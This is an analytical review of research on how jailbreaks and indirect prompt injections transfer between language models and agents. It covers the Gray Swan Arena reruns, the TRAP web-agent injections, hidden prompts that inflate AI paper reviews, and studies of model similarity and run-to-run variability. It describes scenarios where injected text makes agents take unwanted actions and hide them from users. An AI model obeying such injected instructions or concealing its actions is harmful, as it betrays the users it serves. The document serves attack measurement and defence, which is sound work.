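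A string that looks like nonsense to a person may also carry meaning for a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that a model's internal representations of optimised strings lay close to those of the offensive text used to create them and of unseen text with a similar meaning. The paper hypothesises that this is why the strings work, and leaves transfer between models as an open problem. If the hypothesis is right, a string might transfer when two models represent its meaning in the same way.

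How well an attack transfers may depend on how closely it fits its source model, as well as on whether people can read it. In JailBound, the version of the prompts that did better on the source model (71.6% against 48.4%) did worse on all 45 other models. He et al. found a similar trade-off when they changed how they trained their attacker against Gemma 3 27B. One variant raised success on that model from 76.5% to 83.9% but lowered it on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.2% to 31.2%. Even among the unreadable GCG strings, the universal attacks did worse than the single-task ones on Qwen3-4B and better on all three larger Qwen models. Readability can't explain these differences, because each comparison is between attacks of the same general kind.

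### Judges, filters and model age

The success rates in these experiments also depend on the judging method. AgentDojo's program checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted. JailBound's main judge is a language model that is given only the target's reply, so it can mark a reply as unsafe even if the reply doesn't answer the request. Li and colleagues used keyword matching for some tasks and a language model for others.

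He and colleagues scored the same attacks with different judges. Their main judge had also supplied the training signal, so the attacker might have learned to score well with that judge in particular. The attacker trained on two targets averaged 87.1% under the main judge, 86.0% under a second and 77.7% under GPT-4o, which applied a stricter standard. On Llama 3.1 8B, its HarmBench result fell from 84.5% to 70.2% when GPT-4o was the judge. A reader could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference between two target models.

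Commercial providers may also use filters that block a prompt before the model reads it or remove an unsafe answer afterwards. A filter for high perplexity would catch GCG strings far more often than ordinary sentences, which could make unreadable attacks seem less transferable than they are. Filters probably don't explain the whole pattern, because the GCG strings also did badly on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which researchers can run without a commercial provider's filters. Wu and colleagues list filtering, model size and safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on closed models, but say their experiments don't separate the three.

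The effect of model age is also hard to isolate. All the commercial targets are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and newer models were not always safer in these tests. JailBound's prompts succeeded more often on Gemini 3 Pro than on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their success rate on GPT-5.1 was between the rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GCG has also been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train their models against the kind of strings it produces. If they did, the attack failures on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may reflect that training more than a general limit on how well unreadable attacks transfer.

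## A competition that reran 2,679 attacks on 15 models

Most of the attacks in the previous section came from programs that searched for text that would work on a chosen model. People can also write attacks by hand, and a competition gives them a reason to try many models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which participants attacked 13 models. The organisers then ran a sample of the successful attacks on all 13 and on two others. Because the models received the same texts, the results show how much outcome labels change when only the model changes.

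### How the Arena worked

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. The results below come from the first round.

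The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email (18 scenarios), coding agents (15) and agents that operate a graphical interface (8). Each scenario fixed the user's request, the place where the participant could insert text, and the harmful action the attack had to cause. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the content of a marketing email. The attack must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to give the user no sign of what had happened.

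Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often lack this information. The organisers asked model providers to turn off their filters, so these results reflect the models themselves more closely than tests of commercial products do. Each participant saw the models under random names, which made it harder to single out a particular model.

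The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so each model faced a different mix of texts. To compare the models on the same texts, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario. They ran the resulting 2,679 attacks once on each model, except for four models that cannot process images, which received only the 2,449 attacks that didn't require a graphical interface.

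### The same texts with different outcome labels

The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. A dataset that recorded outcomes on Qwen would therefore have about 1,420 positives, while one that recorded outcomes on Opus would have about 67. If the column were labelled only "successful attack", readers couldn't tell which model's outcomes it recorded. If an attack counted as successful when it had ever worked on any model, all 2,679 would be positive, because the organisers selected only attacks that had worked in the contest.

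Dziemian and colleagues call these percentages transfer rates, but each model's total includes the attacks collected from that model. This matters most for Opus. The 44 attacks collected from Opus worked at least half the time when rerun, so they account for at least 22 of its roughly 67 successes. Another 15 or more came from the 150 attacks collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves at most about 30 successes among the other 2,485 attacks, or 1.2%.

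The percentages also depend on the mix of attacks. Most of the set comes from attacks on easily attacked models, because there were more successful attacks on them to sample. Of the attacks in the set, 344 first succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 315 against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Including more attacks that first succeeded against Opus would probably have raised the success rate on every model. The mix can also change which model looks weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate in the contest, but on the curated set its 45% was below Qwen's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%.

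Newer tests also show large differences between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test of injections in documents used for compliance work, reports mean success rates from 89.7% on Qwen2.5 7B to 10.7% on the much newer Claude Sonnet 5. Recent commercial models also differ from each other. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, describes a benchmark of indirect injections in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

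### Attacks from strong and weak source models

Sorting the attacks by source model gives a transfer rate for each pair of models. The table shows part of this matrix.

| Source model | Attacks | Transfer to Claude Opus 4.5 | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | (source) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
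| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on Opus usually worked on weaker models too, while none of the attacks from Qwen worked on Opus. For comparison, Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* gives a transfer rate of 15% to 50% for an earlier Gray Swan contest.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to overcome strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that many models share this weakness. Simpler attacks work on weaker models but fail on stronger ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says in summary that attacks transfer from more robust models to less robust ones "but not the other way around". That is slightly too strong, since more than 10% of the attacks from Sonnet 4.5 worked on the more robust Opus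 4.5.

Some of this pattern could also come from how participants worked. They could see what succeeded on one model and adapt it for another, so an attack may have first worked on a model other than its recorded source. Suppose a participant developed a text that worked on three easy models and then succeeded against Opus with it. The text would count as an attack from Opus, and its success on the three easy models would look like transfer from a strong model to weak ones.

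The rows also differ in their scenarios. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the two main rounds. Even if they also beat it in all four pilot scenarios, its 44 attacks came from at most 17 scenarios. Qwen's 276 attacks came from at least 31, because the organisers took at most nine from each. The scenarios where participants beat Opus may be easier to attack on any model, so a fairer test would compare attacks from the two sources within the same scenario.

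### Do the successes form a nested order?

Outcomes would be easy to predict if testers could rank the models from hardest to easiest to attack, and any text that worked on one model also worked on every easier model. Only 16 of the 32,768 possible patterns of success and failure across the 15 models would fit such a ranking. A dataset maker could then record only the hardest model each text worked on and fill in the other outcomes without testing them.

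The Arena's results only approximate this order. Depending on the target, between 19% and 56% of the attacks from Opus failed on other models, whereas none would have failed if the set were perfectly nested. Chance explains some of these failures, since many attacks also failed when the organisers reran them on the models they came from.

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. They built 630 injections from fixed components and ran all of them on six models, so no participant could adapt a text from one model to another. The agents carried out 18 tasks on copies of popular websites, with 35 injections for each task. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a button or link that led to the attacker's site.

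The table lists the models from lowest to highest attack success rate. Each row gives the number of injections that worked on the source model, then the percentage of those that also worked on each target.

| Source model (successes) | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (80) | – | 73.8 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
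| Llama 4 Maverick (104) | 56.7 | – | 77.9 | 68.3 | 72.1 | 76.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (128) | 56.2 | 63.3 | – | 69.5 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (171) | 38.0 | 41.5 | 52.0 | – | 67.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (192) | 32.8 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 59.9 | – | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (273) | 26.0 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 47.6 | 53.5 | – |

The average transfer rate was 82.5% from GPT-5 and 39.1% from DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that break the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that break weaker ones.

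Part of the asymmetry is arithmetic. GPT-5 followed 80 of the injections, DeepSeek-R1 followed 273, and 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 88.8% of the injections that worked on GPT-5 but only 26.0% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Whenever two models have different attack success rates and some attacks work on both, the transfer rate is higher from the more resistant model.

The size of the overlap is better evidence for a nested order. If the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 were a random sample of the 630, about 43% of them would work on DeepSeek-R1 and 17% on Llama 4 Maverick. The actual figures are 89% and 74%, so the same injections tend to work on different models.

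The wording may not be the main reason, however. Each task had a fixed place for the injection and used either a button or a link, and 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 involved buttons. Korgul and colleagues also tried one set of 35 injections in both forms on the same email task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 followed 46% of them with a button and 6% with a link. Copying the outcome labels from the button version to the link version would therefore make at least 40% of them wrong, even though the model and the persuasive text were the same.

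Buttons explain at most part of the overlap. If half of the injections used them, DeepSeek-R1 followed about 61% of those, still well below 89%. Other differences between the tasks, such as where the injection appeared on the page, could explain some of the rest.

### Results that break the order

Some of the TRAP results do not fit a single ranking of the models by resistance. Of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5, 72 also worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 63 on Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though Claude resisted more of the full set of 630 than Gemini did.

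Llama 4 Maverick followed only 17% of the injections, fewer than any model except GPT-5, but it also completed only 22% of ordinary tasks when there was no attack. Some of its apparent resistance probably comes from difficulty using the websites.

A study of AI paper reviewers provides a clearer exception. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and asked AI models to rate the papers from 1 to 10. They used four prompts copied from real manuscripts. The table shows how much each prompt changed the average rating.

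| Injected prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.66 |
| Prompt 2 | +0.82 | +0.04 | +0.92 |
| Prompt 3 | +0.20 | +1.91 | +2.80 |
| Prompt 4 | +1.24 | +0.67 | +1.38 |

DeepSeek's ratings rose the most for every prompt, so it could go at the vulnerable end of a single ranking. GPT-5 and Gemini have no consistent order, because prompt 3 had a much larger effect on Gemini, while prompts 2 and 4 had a larger effect on GPT-5. Prompt 3 contains an explicit demand to set aside earlier instructions. Prompt 4, which affected GPT-5 the most, has no such demand, so it would probably count as benign under Prompt Guard 2's rule.

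An outcome label for these prompts also needs a threshold, because the result is a change in rating rather than a yes or no. With prompt 3 on DeepSeek, 96% of the papers gained at least two points and 42% gained at least three.

Zhou and colleagues then used AI models to improve the prompts against one reviewer and tested the results on the others. Prompts improved on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's average rating by 2.72 points, while prompts improved on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. This resembles the asymmetry in the Arena. But the same model rewrote the prompts and acted as the reviewer, so the prompts from GPT-5 may have transferred well because GPT-5 is good at writing them, and not only because it is hard to influence.

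Jailbreaks do not always follow this order either. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), templates found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model but only 8% of the time on a 20-billion-parameter one.

These exceptions limit what a dataset maker can infer from a ranking. An attack that has worked on a very resistant model is a good candidate for testing on others, but labeling it a success on those models without testing would introduce errors. The reverse inference is safer in some cases, since none of the 276 attacks from Qwen worked on Opus. But an attack that fails on an easy model can still work on a harder one. In TRAP, nine of the 80 injections that worked on GPT-5 failed on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable of the six models.

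### The 95 published attacks

Gray Swan shares most of the Arena's attack texts only with AI developers and government institutes. It published 95 that had worked on Qwen3 VL and had not transferred to any closed model. According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), this meant that publishing them would not compromise proprietary systems. It could still expose people who use Qwen3 VL to attack.

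All 95 attacks should have a positive presence label, because participants wrote them to redirect an agent. They should also have a positive authorisation label within their scenarios, because the organisers chose actions that the user clearly would not want. The outcome label must be positive for Qwen3 VL and negative for each closed model in the rerun. The rule for choosing the 95 doesn't determine the outcome label for other open models, so the dataset maker would need each model's results.

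The negative labels are also less certain than they look because each comes from a single run. A text with an independent 10% chance of working on each of the contest's nine closed models would fail on all nine 39% of the time. "Failed once on GPT-5" is therefore more accurate than "does not work on GPT-5".

The organisers left out every attack that had worked on any of those closed models, so a developer who runs the 95 published attacks on one of them should expect few successes. A low success rate would be weak evidence that the model is secure.

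### Labeling a text, a template or a strategy

Each outcome in the Arena applies to an exact text, but a dataset maker could also label a template or a strategy. A template is a text with parts that the attacker changes for each use. A strategy is a general approach that very differently worded texts can share.

To find templates, Dziemian and colleagues grouped successful attacks that were nearly alike in meaning. Five groups covered at least three scenarios each. The largest contained 63 texts, all from one participant, that had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

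The 63 contest successes cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of those nine models and 21 scenarios, because each success belongs to one combination. They don't show that every version works on all nine models in all 21 scenarios. An outcome label for the template can record where some version has worked, but each text still needs its own result.

Small changes in wording can affect the outcome considerably. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of a request for a positive review on 50 papers. GPT-OSS-20B's average rating was 6.13 without an injection and between 7.54 and 9.20 with one, depending on the version.

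Template labels are still useful for detection. A blocklist of the 63 exact texts would miss a 64th version, while a detector that recognised the template might catch it. The labels also help when dividing data into training and test sets, because if the 63 texts are split between the two sets, a detector can score well by recognising one participant's template.

Dziemian and colleagues also used language models to sort the attempts into 27 broader strategies, with an average of four per attempt. Success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% across strategies and from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. In this contest, the target model was therefore a better guide to an attempt's chance of success than any one strategy, although the overlap between strategies probably hides some of the differences between them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Against Agent*, using an automated attacker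 that reuses what it has learned, that strategies can also work on models that weren't used to develop them.

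## Twenty open models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts: what predicts transfer

In the Arena's results, an attack's outcome on one model only roughly predicts its outcome on another. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) identifies two measurable properties that improve the prediction: how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model, and how similarly the source and target models represent ordinary text.

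### Strength and success

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The prompts came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, producing about two million responses in total.

The judge, GPT-4o mini with fixed instructions, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much harmful help it gave with the original request, so refusals and irrelevant answers should score 0. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges often count any response without a refusal as a successful jailbreak, which makes transfer look more common than it is.

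They summarised the ten scores for each prompt and model in two ways. If p is the original request, p̃ is the jailbreak prompt made from it, and r₁ to r₁₀ are the model's responses to p̃, then:

strength = the mean of JUDGE(p, r₁), …, JUDGE(p, r₁₀)

success = the maximum of JUDGE(p, r₁), …, JUDGE(p, r₁₀)

For a yes-or-no outcome, they counted a prompt as successful if its maximum was at least 0.5. The two measures can rank prompts differently, as in this invented example:

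| Prompt | Scores of the ten responses | Strength | Maximum | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One 0.9 and nine 0s | 0.09 | 0.9 | Yes |
| B | Ten 0.4s | 0.40 | 0.4 | No |

Prompt B is stronger because it usually gets some harmful help from the model, but only prompt A ever gets a response above the threshold. Taking the maximum of ten responses is a lenient test because a prompt that works one time in ten, on average, has a 65% chance of counting as successful. The choice of measure matters for many prompts, since nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score across its ten responses.

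### How similar are two models?

A language model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers at each of its layers. The lists from two models can have different lengths, and their numbers can stand for different things, so comparing them directly makes little sense. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model represents as similar to each other:

1. They ran the same 10,000 harmless instructions through both models and recorded each model's numbers at the end of the prompt, 80% of the way through its layers.
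2. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose numbers were closest in the same model. These are the prompt's nearest neighbours.
3. They listed every link from a prompt to one of its neighbours, which gives a million links for each model.
4. They divided the number of links on both lists by the number of links on at least one list.

The result is 1 if the models agree about every neighbour and 0 if they agree about none. Suppose there are only four prompts, asking for a bread recipe, a soup recipe, a poem and a song, and each has one nearest neighbour.

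| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in Model A | Nearest neighbour in Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem | Song | Song |
| Song | Poem | Soup recipe |

Three links appear in both models. The song has a different neighbour in each, which adds two more. That makes five links in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

In the real experiment, few pairs of models had a similarity above 0.5. At that level, the two models' sets of 100 neighbours for a prompt have about 67 prompts in common, on average. Random sets would share about one.

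### Results for the pairs of models

Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs of a source and a target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted its success on the target, using AUROC with source strength as the score and target success as the label. They then averaged the two directions for each pair of models, leaving 190 results.

This measure depends only on whether ranking the prompts by their strength on the source helps predict which ones work on the target. Unlike a transfer rate, it doesn't rise just because the target is easy to attack.

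When two models were very similar, a prompt's strength on one always predicted its success on the other fairly well. Dissimilar pairs varied, and some also had high AUROCs. One possible reason is that some of the 313 requests are easier to get answered. If most models answer the same requests, a prompt's strength on one model will predict its success on another even when the models represent text differently.

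The relation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so this finding rests on 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity 80% of the way through the layers because that position predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation look somewhat stronger than it would on new models. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, but Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose in a talk about the work.

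Models from the same family were generally more similar to each other than to models from other families. This is consistent with the finding that GCG injections transferred within the Qwen family but rarely outside it. Family similarity also makes the cause of transfer harder to identify, because related models often share training data, safety training and ways of representing text.

Someone at the talk raised the related objection that a model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so finding a correlation with them is stronger evidence that general representations matter. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the objection still matters to anyone using the measure, because the similarity score might stay high after a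 developer changes a model's safety training.

The type of jailbreak also affected transfer. According to *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the published version of the study, prompts that ask a model to play a character transferred far more often than prompts that disguise a request with a cipher. The paper's explanation is that ordinary language uses representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Ability may also matter, since a model that can't decode a request can't give harmful help with it.

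Even character prompts don't work well on every model. Angell mentioned one that was very strong on only about three to six of the 20 models.

### Evidence that similarity is a cause

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar and checked whether transfer increased. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained one model in each pair to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. Similarity rose at most from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. After this training, prompts that were strong on the imitating model worked better on the model it had imitated in all three pairs.

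The imitated model did not change during this experiment, so its results on the fixed set of 10,329 prompts stayed the same. The training changed which prompts were strong on the imitating model. For example, the character prompt that Angell mentioned was initially very strong on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen learned to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it resisted that prompt much better, so its list of strong prompts contained fewer that would fail on Llama.

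This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation alone, but it comes from only three pairs. Imitation can also change a model's style and its readiness to refuse, so the training may have altered more than similarity. Transfer also did not closely follow the similarity score as training went on. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

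*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) supports the similarity explanation with attacks that directly alter a model's internal activity instead of its input. These attacks jailbroke the language models they were made for but failed on others. Among models that process both images and text, such attacks could transfer when the models' internal representations were closely enough aligned.

### Do prompts that break large models also break small ones?

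The tighter relation among large models suggests that small models may be less reliable stand-ins. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) directly tested transfer from large models to small ones in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*. They wanted a small "draft" model to answer each prompt first, so that a safety classifier could check the draft answers before the prompt reached the main model.

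Jailbreaks created for three models with 14 billion to 72 billion parameters were run on six small models with 125 million to about 1 billion. Those made with GCG had transfer rates of up to 88%. For AutoDAN, a search method that produces more readable prompts, the highest rate was 53%, and most were below 20%.

Model size doesn't explain why prompts transferred better to some small models than to others. GCG prompts transferred well to SmolLM-135M but much less to SmolLM2-135M, a later model of the same size. Transfer also depended on the source model. On the two most vulnerable small models, prompts about violence worked between 70% and 90% of the time when they were made for Llama 3 70B and Phi-3 medium, but often less than 20% of the time when they were made for Qwen1.5 72B.

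GCG did better than the more readable method, which is surprising because GCG strings transferred poorly in most of the earlier experiments. Cai and colleagues suggest that GCG produces more general jailbreaks. Another possibility is that the small models would have answered many of the requests without any jailbreak, since a GCG prompt contains the request in plain words. GCG's transfer rates were about as high early in the optimisation as at the end, which suggests that optimising the string contributed little. Testing the plain requests on the small models would help settle this.

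The rates are also hard to interpret because Cai and colleagues' formula doesn't match their description of the results. The formula gives the share of all prompts that worked on both models, but they describe their results as the share of prompts successful on the large model that also worked on the small one. If 30 of 100 prompts work on the large model and 24 of those also work on the small one, the formula gives 24% and the description gives 80%. If they used the formula, AutoDAN's low rates may partly mean that few of its prompts worked on the large models.

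The judge was a safety classifier, and like JailBound's judge, it can flag a reply that doesn't answer the request. The paper counts one such reply as a transfer: the prompt asks about automating hate speech, and the smallest model responds with a remark about how often the bot would try to kill it. StrongREJECT's judge would probably give that reply a low score.

For detection, an unhelpful reply can still be informative. Harmless prompts almost never led the small models to produce unsafe content, so even a few unsafe drafts are a warning sign. Cai and colleagues generated 20 drafts for each prompt and blocked the prompt if the classifier flagged more than 15% of them. This method missed an average of 57% fewer GCG jailbreaks than the same classifier reading only the prompt, but only 8% fewer AutoDAN jailbreaks. It helps most with the attacks that transfer best. It still accepted 98% of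 harmless prompts.

### Evidence that success depends on features of one model

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) puts more weight on the differences between models. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The letters in the last column stand for different methods.

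| Model | Median success rate across methods | Highest success rate | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | A |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | B |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | C |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | D |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | C |

Four different methods came first on the five models, so a list of the most dangerous methods for one model could be a poor guide to another.

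Kirch and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any of its response, a probe had to predict whether the jailbreak would succeed. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

The probes were less accurate on attack methods absent from their training data. Their accuracy was often below 50%, and the average for each pairing of probe type and model ranged from 41% on Qwen2.5 7B to 79% on Ministral 8B. Kirch and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of features specific to each attack type and model, rather than one feature they all share.

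The probe results support this conclusion's claim about attack types better than its claim about models. Kirch and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same model, so they did not check whether a probe's results on one model would hold for another. They also acknowledge that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success*, by Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, provides some evidence for such features. They extracted a pattern of internal activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to make jailbreaks from very different classes less effective. They suggest that various jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism. Both findings could be true if different methods act on the same mechanism in different ways, because a probe trained on some methods might not detect others.

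Kirch and colleagues' results are compatible with Angell and colleagues' results. Two similar models could share the specific features that make one attack work and another fail. All five of Kirch and colleagues' models are also smaller than 14 billion parameters, the size above which Angell and colleagues found the tighter relation.

### Predicting results for an untested model

A jailbreak prompt's strength therefore depends on both the text and the model, but its strength on one model gives some information about its strength on others, particularly similar ones.

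The neighbour measure requires access to a model's internal activity, which closed models don't provide. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared models by their responses instead. They sent the same test prompts to 79 open and closed models, converted each response into numbers with a separate program, and treated models as similar if their responses were similar. They could then estimate a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models most like it.

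This estimate from similar models was most useful when the new model had been tested on very few prompts. The best method tested combined it with the new model's own results on those prompts, giving those results 11% of the weight with one test prompt and 73% with 50. By two test prompts, the combined method was at least as accurate as using the average for other models from the same provider. Harmless test prompts worked about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester could make a first estimate without sending any attacks.

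Helm and colleagues predict one overall rate for each model, though, not the outcome for each text. Two models could each have 30% of a set of prompts succeed against them without any prompt succeeding against both. *One Leak Away* (2025) predicts outcomes for individual prompts, but only for models made by further training the same base model. For versions of Llama 2 7B, the base model's internal activity was enough to predict, with about 75% accuracy or higher, whether a jailbreak would transfer to an unseen version.

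Even a good prediction for individual prompts can't replace an outcome label if successes are rare. Suppose a team has measured the strength of 1,000 jailbreaks on Model A, and 20 of them work on Model B, a similar model that it hasn't tested. The team selects the strongest prompts on Model A, which include 16 of the 20 successes and 98 (10%) of the 980 failures. Only 14% of the 114 selected prompts work on Model B. The team could find most of the successful jailbreaks by testing only those 114, but if it labeled them all as successful without testing them, 98 of the labels would be wrong.

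## The same prompt run again, and run on the next version

Even testing a text directly on a model can give a misleading label, because the model's output is partly random and the next run may end differently. A label that was right for one version of a model may also be wrong for the next.

### Variation when nothing has changed

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, begin a study of jailbreak testing with a prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, although the method that produced it had a published attack success rate of 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 80% was measured on a closed model and the 5 in 10 on an open one. Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81%.

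The study's main experiments mostly test the judge. Monteuuis and colleagues ran the judge ten times on each jailbreak and counted a success only if every run found harm. This lowered attack success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single run. The drop disappeared when they turned off the judge's randomness, so the target model didn't cause it.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence about the target model in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. None succeeded with one response per request. They then generated 100 responses to each request at the default randomness setting of Ollama, a program for running open models, and half of the requests succeeded, according to a judge based on the Qwen3 model.

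These results don't contradict each other. If every response had a 0.7% chance of success, about half of the requests would succeed at least once in 100 responses. A single response to each of the 50 requests would produce no successes about 70% of the time. But a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses could produce the same pattern if it checked all of them. Some of the responses were also incoherent or unrelated to the request.

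Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical responses. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two differently worded responses can still have the same outcome, so these figures don't show how often a jailbreak label would change.

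Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the Arena on the same models. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models, and on some of the more vulnerable models, worked again at least 50% of the time. Up to half of these attacks would therefore lose their positive label if the dataset maker used the second run instead of the first.

The same prompt may also get different results for reasons other than the model's randomness. In some scenarios, another language model simulated the output of the agent's tools, so the agent may not have seen the same material on both runs. Most scenarios also used a language model to judge whether the agent's reply concealed the attack. An agent could carry out the harmful action both times but fail the concealment test on the second run because it mentioned the action to the user.

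Selecting texts because they worked once also makes their first success rate higher than their second. If participants tried 1,000 texts that each had a 5% chance of working, about 50 would succeed. On a second run, we would expect only two or three of those 50 to succeed again. The Arena's rerun rates were much higher than 5%, so most of the sampled attacks on these models probably weren't lucky successes.

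A rerun rate of 50% could mean that each attack works half the time, in which case the labels would keep changing from run to run. It could also mean that half the attacks work almost every time and the rest hardly ever do, in which case a few more runs would separate the reliable attacks from the others. Dziemian and colleagues recommend repeated runs for more stable results.

### What a few runs can show

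If a text succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

- two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p)
- at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ

| Success rate per run | Two runs disagree | At least one success in ten runs | Ten successes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | almost 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 65% | almost 0% |
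| 30% | 42% | 97% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 18% | almost 100% | 35% |

A text that works 30% of the time will get different labels from two single runs 42% of the time. It will almost always get a positive label if one success in ten runs is enough, as in Angell and colleagues' study of 20 open models. It will almost never get one if ten successes in a row are required, as in one of the rules Monteuuis and colleagues propose for selecting jailbreaks.

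The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Vicuna, an open model. One rewrites the request, and the other places it in a fictional story. Rewriting was ahead by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the story method only one, but behind by 50 points when both could generate up to five. The second setup also allowed the rewriting method fewer separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

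A text that fails repeatedly may still work some of the time. If its true success rate were 26%, it would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so ten failures rule out only rates above about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. That limit is 95% after one failure, about 10% after 30 and 3% after 100. A text that failed in all ten runs could still succeed hundreds of times if an attacker sent it to thousands of users.

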